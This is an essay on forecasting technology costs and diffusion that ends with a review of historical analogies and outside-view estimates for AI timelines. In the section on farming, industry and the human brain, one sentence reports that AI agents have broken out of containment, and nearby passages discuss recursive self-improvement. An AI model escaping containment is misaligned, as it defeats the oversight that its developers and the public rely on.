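Technologies that do the same job can have very different cost trends. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term direction. Nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Nuclear and solar power were both new in the 1950s, but a forecaster who used one as the analogy for the other would have got the direction of solar costs wrong.

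Farmer and Lafond tested how well a technology's own past predicts its cost. They assume the logarithm of the cost follows a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that has a permanent effect. If a shortage raises the cost by 20%, the forecast starts from the higher cost.

The earlier *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and others, 2013) fitted a fixed trend line instead of starting from the latest price. Solar costs had recently risen above that line, so the solar forecast began with a sudden drop back toward it. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

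A random-walk forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and t the number of years ahead. The variance of the error is then

K²(t + t²/m).

The table gives the typical error, K√(t + t²/m), in multiples of K. The t term comes from future shocks, and the t²/m term comes from misjudging the drift.

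| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

A long record of past costs makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but it cuts the typical error of a 20-year forecast by more than 40%.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Using six years of data at a time, they made every forecast the records allowed, 8,212 in all. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out more slowly than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with a single number, the same for every technology,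 chosen to match the observed errors.

### A worked case

Their forecast for solar modules shows how the formula works. Costs had been falling by about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 15%, and the record contained 33 yearly changes. The forecast runs 17 years, from 2013 to 2030:

1. *Expected change.* On the logarithmic scale, the cost falls by 0.10 × 17 = 1.7, which takes it from $0.82 to about $0.15 per watt.
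2. *Typical error.* t + t²/m is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8, so the typical error is 0.15 × √25.8 ≈ 0.76.
3. *Correction for runs of good and bad years.* This raises the typical error to about 1.03.

For modules to cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, the error would have to cancel the whole expected fall of 1.7. The correction raises the chance of this from a little over 1% to the 5% that Farmer and Lafond report.

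The gap between the two figures shows how much the reference class of other technologies matters. The drift and the size of the shocks come from solar modules alone. The correction, which roughly quadruples the estimated chance of no progress, comes from the other technologies. So does the evidence that the ranges are about the right width, which 33 years of solar prices could not provide.

The forecast gives a 95% chance that solar modules will cost between about $0.02 and $1.13 per watt in 2030, which is a wide range. By 2024 they were selling on the world market for little more than $0.10, which is still within the range but less than half the $0.27 that the trend gives for that year.

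Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks. The cost of computer memory chips fell by about 0.45 a year on the logarithmic scale, with shocks of 0.38. Based on 33 past changes, the basic formula implies that their cost will fall to about a ninetieth of its starting value over ten years, give or take a factor of four. For geothermal electricity, it implies a fall of about 40%, give or take 8%. Forecasts about computing have often come true, but a forecaster can be sure that memory will get much cheaper and still be far off on the price.

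The hindcasts probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they would be for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its costs were falling, and dropped 13 that failed the test, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster with six years of data wouldn't know which technologies were about to stop improving. The sample is also lopsided, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. They report that their basic results hold when they change which data they include, but they found some evidence that progress was slower than the trend predicted over periods longer than 11 years.

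### Does it help to know how much will be made?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though it uses more information and was given the true future output, which no real forecaster would have.

Cumulative output grows smoothly because one bad year of sales barely changes the total number of units ever made. For most technologies this total rose at a nearly constant rate, so the two rules give almost the same forecast. For solar modules, both implied that costs would fall by about 12% a year. A forecaster who also had to predict output would probably lose the small advantage that Wright's law had in the test.

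The choice between the rules matters more for policy. If producing more solar panels makes them cheaper, a government can lower the price by subsidizing early buyers. Moore's law implies that the price will fall at the same rate without the subsidy. But lower prices also increase sales, so a correlation between output and cost doesn't show which causes the other, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal relationship.

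Their estimates also show that it is risky to forecast one technology's costs using another's learning rate. Early studies suggested that costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a figure that Lafond and colleagues attribute to a biased sample. Their own estimates imply rates of 23% for solar modules, 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines. After ten doublings, a technology's cost would fall to 7% of its original level at the solar rate, but only to 61% at the wind rate.

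### Models against experts

People who favor expert elicitation often begin by criticizing the alternatives. Bistline (2014), in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, argues that analysts can't rely on past trends or comparisons with other technologies to forecast how an energy technology will develop. Experts may know about a new design before it appears in any cost data, and an emerging technology may have no data to extrapolate.

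Meng, Way and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They compared expert elicitations with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using each to forecast 2019 costs from various earlier years. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyzer, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

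CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* summarizes the results:

- *Ranges.* The models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost.
- *Central forecasts.* The models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.
- *Direction of error.* For five of the six, the median forecasts were too high, so costs fell faster than either the models or the experts expected.

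The first result could simply mean that the models gave wider ranges, since a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. Elicitations do tend to produce narrower ranges, as Meng and colleagues found when they used both methods to forecast costs in 2030. But wider ranges can't explain why the models' medians were also closer.

The comparison covers only six technologies, and they amount to fewer than six independent tests because two are forms of wind power, two are electrolyzers, and governments' climate policies affected all of them. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that models will beat experts in most cases. The comparison also leaves out historical analogies, so it doesn't show how well they would have predicted the same costs.

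Meng and colleagues attribute the pessimism of both methods to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. A model that extends past costs can't account for a new policy. Experts could in principle anticipate one, as some anticipated the funding and new methods behind COVID-19 vaccines, but they mostly didn't for energy technologies.

Expert forecasts of technology costs have erred in both directions, so it would be a mistake to correct them by assuming that experts are always too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. But *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. The direction of the error seems to depend on the technology, and an analyst would have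 to know that direction in advance to correct a forecast.

Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design* combined 16 elicitations, in which 169 experts forecast the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. Experts from private companies were generally more confident than those from universities and government, so the choice of experts can change the width of a forecast's range. The forecasts can't be checked until 2030, so the study doesn't show which group was right.

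Elicitation might improve if technical experts worked in rounds with people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. An engineer may know how cheap a turbine could become but not whether a government will pay for thousands of them. This approach could address the failure that Meng and colleagues describe, but it has been tested only in a pilot study, which is too little to show whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

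### The wind forecasts of 2015

The best-documented failure of expert elicitation is a forecast of wind power costs. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 of the world's leading wind experts in 2015 for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). The experts' median forecast was that the cost of wind electricity would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm.

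Over the next five years, costs fell far faster than the first survey had predicted. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. That would make wind power in 2050 about half as expensive as predicted in the first survey.

The survey was careful. The 2020 version, which built on it, asked for low, median and high estimates, and for the separate parts of the cost, such as construction, operation, financing and how long a wind farm lasts. Bolton's experiments suggest that splitting up a forecast like this can protect people from a misleading first impression. A change that affects most of the parts at once can still throw the forecast off.

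Extending the long-term trend would also have missed much of the fall in costs. Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory that conducted the surveys, estimates in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35% to 46% over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate.

Extrapolating the recent fall in costs from 2020 would have been a mistake too. Clean Air Task Force (2023) describes canceled offshore wind projects and failed auctions in Britain and the United States, along with moderate cost increases for onshore wind and solar power. It blames rigid reliance on specific forecasts and advises planners to consider what happens if costs stop falling or rise.

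The experts surveyed in 2020 largely avoided this error. They forecast a fall of 37% to 49% over about 30 years, which is only 1.5% to 2% a year, so they had accepted the new, lower cost as a starting point without expecting the recent pace to continue. Farmer and Lafond's random walk also starts from the latest cost, and their tests favored estimating the drift from a long record (16 yearly changes where the data allowed). It is too early to judge the accuracy of the 2020 forecasts for 2050.

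### Borrowing a learning rate

A new technology has no long record, so a forecaster who wants to use Wright's law must get the learning rate from somewhere else. Sievert and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this that combines expert judgment with a form of analogy. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Experts rate how complex each component of the new technology is and how much it must be customized for each site.
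2. The analyst matches these ratings to a type in an existing classification of energy technologies.
3. The past learning rates of that type supply a range of learning rates for the component.
4. Wright's law turns that range into a range of future costs.

The method resembles structured analogies, because experts judge the target and a fixed rule produces the forecast. But here the experts judge only the design, which they are better placed to know than the cost. They have forecast costs poorly for new technologies. They also don't choose the precedents, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one.

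These two features also plausibly affect cost directly. A factory that makes millions of identical solar panels has many chances to try small improvements, whereas a nuclear plant is enormous and partly designed for its site. Goodwin and colleagues found that matching consumer products on 13 features barely helped to predict their sales. Two features that directly affect cost may be a better basis for comparison than a long list that merely describes the product.

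Sievert and colleagues checked the method on the past costs of solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but a wide range overlaps easily, all three technologies had already been built in large numbers, and the researchers knew how the costs had turned out. A stricter test would be to classify technologies that are now at an early stage, publish their projected cost ranges, and later compare those ranges with actual costs.

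Even with the right learning rate, the forecaster must decide which installations to count. Suppose companies have installed 15 gigawatts of an older type of electrolyzer and 1 gigawatt of a newer type, and then install another 15 gigawatts of the newer one. The learning rate is 20%. If only installations of the newer type lower its cost, the relevant total has doubled four times and the cost falls by 59%. If installations of both types lower it, the combined total has risen from 16 to 31 gigawatts, slightly less than one doubling, and the cost falls by only 19%.

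These figures are invented, but *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds the same problem in real forecasts for electrolyzers, where several defensible ways of counting experience give substantially different costs at the same learning rate. The paper recommends comparing these ways of counting instead of relying on one by default. Choosing among them is another instance of the reference class problem, even though the forecasting method looks purely numerical.

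### Forecasting how widely a technology will spread

Cheap technologies don't always become common. Seba predicted the price of electric cars well, but not how people would travel. Researchers often forecast adoption directly by fitting an S-curve to the data so far.

The main difficulty is estimating where the curve will level off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of the curve in which the yearly growth rate is k(1 − (Y/L)^β). Here Y is the current level of use, L is the final level, k is the initial growth rate, and β, which the paper sets at 2/3, controls how early growth begins to slow. A technology that starts out growing by 30% a year still grows by about 26% a year when it has reached 5% of its final level. Ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide such a small slowdown, so L is hard to estimate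 at that stage. At half of the final level, growth has fallen to about 11% a year, and L is much easier to estimate.

Wagenvoort and colleagues assembled the histories of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their growth curves have much the same shape after adjusting for speed, size and starting date. They then ran hindcasts that combined each technology's early data with the growth rates and curve shape typical of the whole collection, which served as a reference class. Even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level, the typical forecast was within a factor of two of the actual outcome, in some cases many decades ahead.

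This is probably the strongest evidence that the histories of other technologies can help forecast a new one. It comes from far more cases than Goodwin and colleagues' test on 21 products, and the forecasters didn't know the final market size. But they used the whole collection rather than picking the technology most like the target, so the result gives little support to an anchor-year claim.

The collection also has a large gap, because it includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their estimated final level and leaves out those that never caught on or are still in the middle of their growth. A forecaster who applies the method to web3 therefore assumes that web3 will complete an S-curve, which many skeptics dispute. The researchers also derived some of the method's settings, including the shape of the curve, from the same 120 technologies they used to test it.

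The project's history shows how a reference class can mislead forecasters about the shape of a growth curve. In a seminar on an earlier version, which covered 47 technologies, Farmer described the curves with a different formula, the Gompertz curve. In later tests, Gompertz forecasts made at an early stage were far too confident and strongly biased toward predicting too little growth. Wagenvoort (2026) gives a likely reason in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, the doctoral thesis that includes the project. Averaging many technologies that grow at different speeds produces a curve that looks like a Gompertz curve, even when none of them follows one.

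The thesis also finds that standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. This may help explain why so many forecasts underestimated solar power. The thesis estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its final level.

The resulting forecasts for 2050 are correspondingly wide. Solar power supplied about 1.9 petawatt-hours of energy in 2024. The thesis gives a median of about 80 petawatt-hours for 2050, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. The working paper gives a similar median, about 85, but a range of 18 to 290. The top of the range fell by more than a third between two versions of the same method, which suggests treating it as a rough guide. Both versions give a range of 4 to 17 for wind, which is further along its curve.

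*Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026), from the same Oxford institute, argues that S-curves usefully summarize what has happened but should not be mistaken for laws or causes. Careless use can make a contested political process look inevitable, as happened in Arbib and Seba's forecast of driverless taxis.

### When there is no steady trend to extend

Data are especially scarce for forecasts about a single country. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) covers small-scale technologies such as heat pumps, electric cars and solar panels. Their early growth depends heavily on local conditions that have little to do with the technology, and many countries have only a few years of data. A forecaster could base the forecast on growth in a country that started earlier, but would have to judge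 whether local conditions in the two countries are similar.

Trends can also change after decades of data. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of space launches has followed Wright's law closely, but that the learning rate increased around 2010. A forecaster in 2009 with half a century of records would have underestimated how quickly costs would fall. The study now forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 by 2040. Its main scenario assumes that the payload sent into orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. Starting from 2010 has some statistical support, but, as with the choice of an anchor year, a different starting year would give a different forecast.

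Farmer and Lafond's ranges partly allow for breaks, because several of the technologies they tested had them. In their records, breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is more reassuring for someone who forecasts many technologies than for someone who has invested in one.

Before a product goes on sale, there is no adoption trend to extrapolate. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) draws on a theory that explains adoption by seven perceptions, such as how useful and how easy to use people expect a product to be. A company can measure these with a survey before launch. But people can only report impressions of a product they can picture, and someone asked about the internet in 1985 would have had to picture it by comparing it with something else.

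## Historical analogies in forecasts of AI

People who forecast AI can draw on many measured trends and expert surveys, but much of the public argument is about which past case AI resembles. Suggestions include the early internet, factory electrification, the Industrial Revolution and the evolution of the human brain. Depending on which analogy they choose, people predict that AI will transform the world over several decades or within weeks.

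### Which year of the internet is it?

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) published an article that compared AI to the internet of the 1990s and the computers of the 1960s in arguing that the United States needed a national AI strategy to stay ahead of China. The next month, Smith (2025) wrote in the same magazine that the comparison with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s had become "impossible to ignore".

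Others chose earlier years. In February 2026, *We've Seen This Movie Before*, an article on the training site Scrum.org, compared companies' disappointing returns on AI with the internet's slow start in 1995. In June, *Is 2026 is the 1996 of AI?*, a newsletter from Navexa, which sells portfolio-tracking software, suggested that 2026 was like 1996, not 1999.

These years are close together, but what followed them was very different. The table shows the change in the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, in the five years after the end of each year. It also shows the approximate share of American adults who used the internet.

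| Anchor year | Nasdaq five years later | Adults online, then and five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Up 135% | 14%, then about 50% |
| 1996 | Up 51% | Just over 20%, then about 55% |
| 1999 | Down 47% | About 45%, then 63% |

The choice of year matters much more for a claim about share prices than for a claim about the technology. An investor should buy technology shares if the present resembles 1996 and sell them if it resembles 1999. But internet use rose in all three periods, which all fall within the surge in US productivity that began around 1995.

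Smith's comparison is mainly about prices and investment. It could prove right even if AI becomes as important as its promoters expect, because the internet kept spreading after internet stocks crashed. AI share prices could also resemble those of 1999 even if AI has changed people's work only about as much as the internet had by 1995.

Other measures match AI to different years of the web's development. Nielsen, in *How Big Is AI?*, dates the commercial web from the Mosaic browser in 1993 and commercial generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. By age, AI in 2026 matches the web in 1997. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, a number the internet reached only in about 2004, so counting users gives a much later year.

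Smith gave no date for a crash. If September 2025 had matched September 1999, share prices would have peaked in March 2026, but Navexa was still describing a bull market in June. If it matched September 1998 or 1997 instead, the peak would come in 2027 or 2028, so a comparison with "the late 1990s" fits a peak in any of those three years.

The Scrum.org article uses 1995 as an analogy to argue that weak early returns are to be expected at this stage. But weak early returns are also common among technologies that later fail. *In its larval state* (2026), from Seth's Blog, asks whether AI is more like the web and email or virtual reality headsets, and a disappointing first year is consistent with either comparison.

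### Electricity and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the most detailed case for comparing AI to technologies that spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply small effects.

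Their argument divides the spread of a technology into stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each:

1. *Invention.* Researchers develop large language models.
2. *Innovation.* A company turns them into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. *Early adoption.* Individuals use the editor to create simple apps.
4. *Adaptation.* People and organizations change how they work, and software becomes extremely personalized.

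Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first does little to speed up the last. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

"Decades" covers a wide range. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, and the surge in factory productivity began 37 years later. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, and the productivity surge from computers began 24 years later. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a 37-year delay would put the surge from AI in 2059, and a 24-year delay would put it in 2046. Two cases can't show whether the delay is shrinking, but if it is, the surge may come before 2046.

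In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that AI adoption has been slower than people think. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

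They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later. This argument is weaker, because ChatGPT's growth had sped up again by the time they wrote. But they are right that the number of users doesn't show how much people have changed the way they work, which was the slow part of adopting electricity.

They make some predictions that can be checked, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated scores on its own benchmark and estimated that AI models would match the best human forecasters in about November 2026. Evidence on the first prediction should therefore come soon, although matching people is not the same as clearly beating them.

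The guide also said AI researchers were nowhere close to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Evidence from 2026 counts against this. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This is a large step toward recursive self-improvement, though people still direct the work.

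In the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. The exception makes sense, since electric motors never designed better electric motors. But it also means that the fastest scenario would not count against the analogy, because the framework does not cover it. Narayanan still claims that, even in that scenario, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

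Four months later, after AI had solved a famous mathematics problem, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change would limit the pace of AI's effects. This is consistent with the guide, which said that a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more skeptical of the framework, because the framework predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly.

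Several other people argue along similar lines:

- The roboticist Brooks writes that it takes about a human lifetime to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world economy. He reviews his own predictions from 2018 every January, which few people who argue from history do.
- Historian Lee Vinsel, in How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), says that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.
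- At an OpenAI event, mathematician Terence Tao compared the present to a time when people had cars but the roads were still built for horses.

In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the economic researchers Erdil and Besiroglu prefer the Industrial Revolution as an analogy for AI. They argue that it took much more than extra horsepower, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change at the same time, and that intelligent machines would likewise be only one part of a larger transition. The analogy gives a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't imply any particular length, including the 30 years in the title.

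### Farming, industry and the human brain

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, raises the possibility that AI is too unlike earlier technologies for comparisons with them to hold. People who believe this usually turn to larger precedents instead, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in a long 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson uses farming and industry as his precedents. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a series of growth rates to two million years of estimated world output. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years among farmers, and 15 years after industrialization. Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

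Yudkowsky's precedent is the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. He concludes that a modest improvement in an AI's design could enormously increase what it can do. The improvement could also come very quickly, because a program that can rewrite itself doesn't have to wait for natural selection.

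Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about who makes the gains. Farming and industry spread through whole economies, with many people contributing and copying each other, so Hanson expects many AI developers to advance together. Yudkowsky thinks one system could pull far ahead of the others, as humans did among the apes. Hanson can reply that people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before growth sped up, which suggests that shared knowledge mattered more than brain design. Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees had the same amount of time and built up nothing comparable.

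Hanson bases his forecast on two past jumps and Yudkowsky bases his on one, so neither has much evidence of how far the next jump could differ from the last. Yudkowsky gave no date. Hanson expected a new growth mode within about a century, and world output, which still takes about 20 years to double, shows no sign of it yet.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago, he and other computer scientists found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematics problems. Both have now happened. Large companies with many public releases produced these advances, which fits Hanson's picture better than the basement story. But Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about what happens after AI can do AI research,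 so it has not been fully tested.

### How often technologies jump

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts reported on sudden progress in ordinary technologies, using 37 measures such as the size of ships and the strength of explosives. For each advance, it calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For ten of them, the answer was more than a century. These included the atomic bomb, which multiplied the power of explosives of a given weight, and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which greatly shortened the crossing.

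Large jumps happen, but ten in 37 measures probably overstates how common they are. The researchers chose many of the measures because someone had suggested they contained a jump. Many of the records also cover centuries, so the chance of a jump in any given year is small.

The same calculation is possible for AI. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AGI Progress Journal*, Akimov's personal tracker of AI forecasts, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 870 minutes, when the trend predicted 446. That is nearly one extra doubling. Estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, so the model was about that far ahead of the trend. By AI Impacts' standard, this is a very small jump.

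AI progress in mathematics has been fast, but without an obvious jump. Patel describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they solved open research problems and then one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Many experts were surprised, but a steady trend can also surprise experts who didn't extrapolate it.

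### Four reference classes for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) takes the most explicit outside view of AI. Davidson estimates the chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) by the end of 2036, and defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Davidson bases the estimate only on how long people have tried to build AGI, how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into the effort, and the fact that it had not succeeded by the end of 2020, and ignores nearly everything about how AI works.

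The simplest version treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as one attempt. Suppose the first year had a 1 in N chance of success. After n failures, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n), because each failure suggests that the problem is harder. The chance of at least one success in the following k years is then

k/(N + n + k − 1).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained. A rule from the mathematician Laplace sets N at 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson rejects this because it means AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, and uses reference classes to find a better N. The table shows what each class implies.

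| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic), and above 1/3,000 | 4% to 12%, and above 0.5% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Below 9%, or perhaps 4% | Weakly informative |
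| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

The first class is based on 11 projects from the history of science and technology that succeeded after a median of 75 years. Davidson chose a cautious figure partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The second class is used to check whether the method is too optimistic. It is if fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the method predicts that several will arrive every decade.

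Davidson settled on about 1/300, which gives 4%. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised the central estimate to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. The final estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It combines these versions using weights Davidson set by intuition, and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

Davidson reports every class and states how far to trust each one, which an anchor-year claim never does. The classes also agree more closely than the three in the home battery example. But they mostly set bounds on the answer rather than estimate it, and Davidson says all the arguments are fairly weak and that someone else could reasonably choose figures at least three times higher or lower.

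The method also shows how an outside view leaves out recent progress in AI. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, with ten to go. With N at 300, the calendar-year formula now gives 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4%. It counts 2026 as one more failed year, although AI solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. Davidson meant the estimate as a starting point for people to adjust as other evidence came in, and that adjustment now matters far more than the estimate itself.

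The reference class of mathematical conjectures is also out of date. Its rate of 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year is based on the work of human mathematicians, but Patel reports that AI has recently produced hundreds of important results.

### From mathematics to AI research

Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, uses mathematics as the precedent. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

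The argument starts from AI's record in mathematics, where models have been better at solving well-defined problems than at asking good questions or inventing new theories. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can test that without any theory.

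One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had worked out important parts of it before it was published in 2017, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Patel thinks that persistent systems with wide knowledge would find such combinations of existing ideas sooner.

This precedent is closer than electricity to what it is used to predict. It involves the same models and the same few years, so differences between historical periods matter much less. Patel also has direct evidence from AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

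The main weakness is that results may take longer to check in AI research than in formal mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while testing an AI idea may require an expensive training run. In a June 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, discussed two related limits: it can take a century to recognize the value of a new concept, and many real-world tasks don't fit the environments in which models practice. The second limit matters most for the step from AI research to "every field", where Patel relies more on the speed of automated research than on the precedent.

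Ege Erdil, who argued by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, about 14 years away. The title of the 2025 podcast gave 30 years, although the two may not refer to the same event. Patel and Erdil have seen the same results in mathematics, so they disagree mostly about how much the rest of the economy resembles mathematics.

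In Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician compares the solution of the first of these problems to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Within about ten years of that match, programs on ordinary computers could beat the world champion. People still play chess because they enjoy watching other people play it, but it isn't clear that anyone will pay for human proofs for the same reason.

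### Forecasts by trend and by experts

Several forecasts of AI made by other methods can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 subject experts. It later checked their forecasts for four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

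Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The four benchmarks partly measure the same thing, so their forecasting misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Superforecasters often start from base rates, and the base rate for dramatic progress on a new benchmark would have been a poor guide in 2022.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about precedents, also gave different forecasts for the Olympiad. Christiano, an AI researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, gave an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is weak evidence, and both thought it unlikely.

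AI researchers' forecasts were less accurate on a harder problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several proof-checking programs accepted all 17 million lines of the proof.

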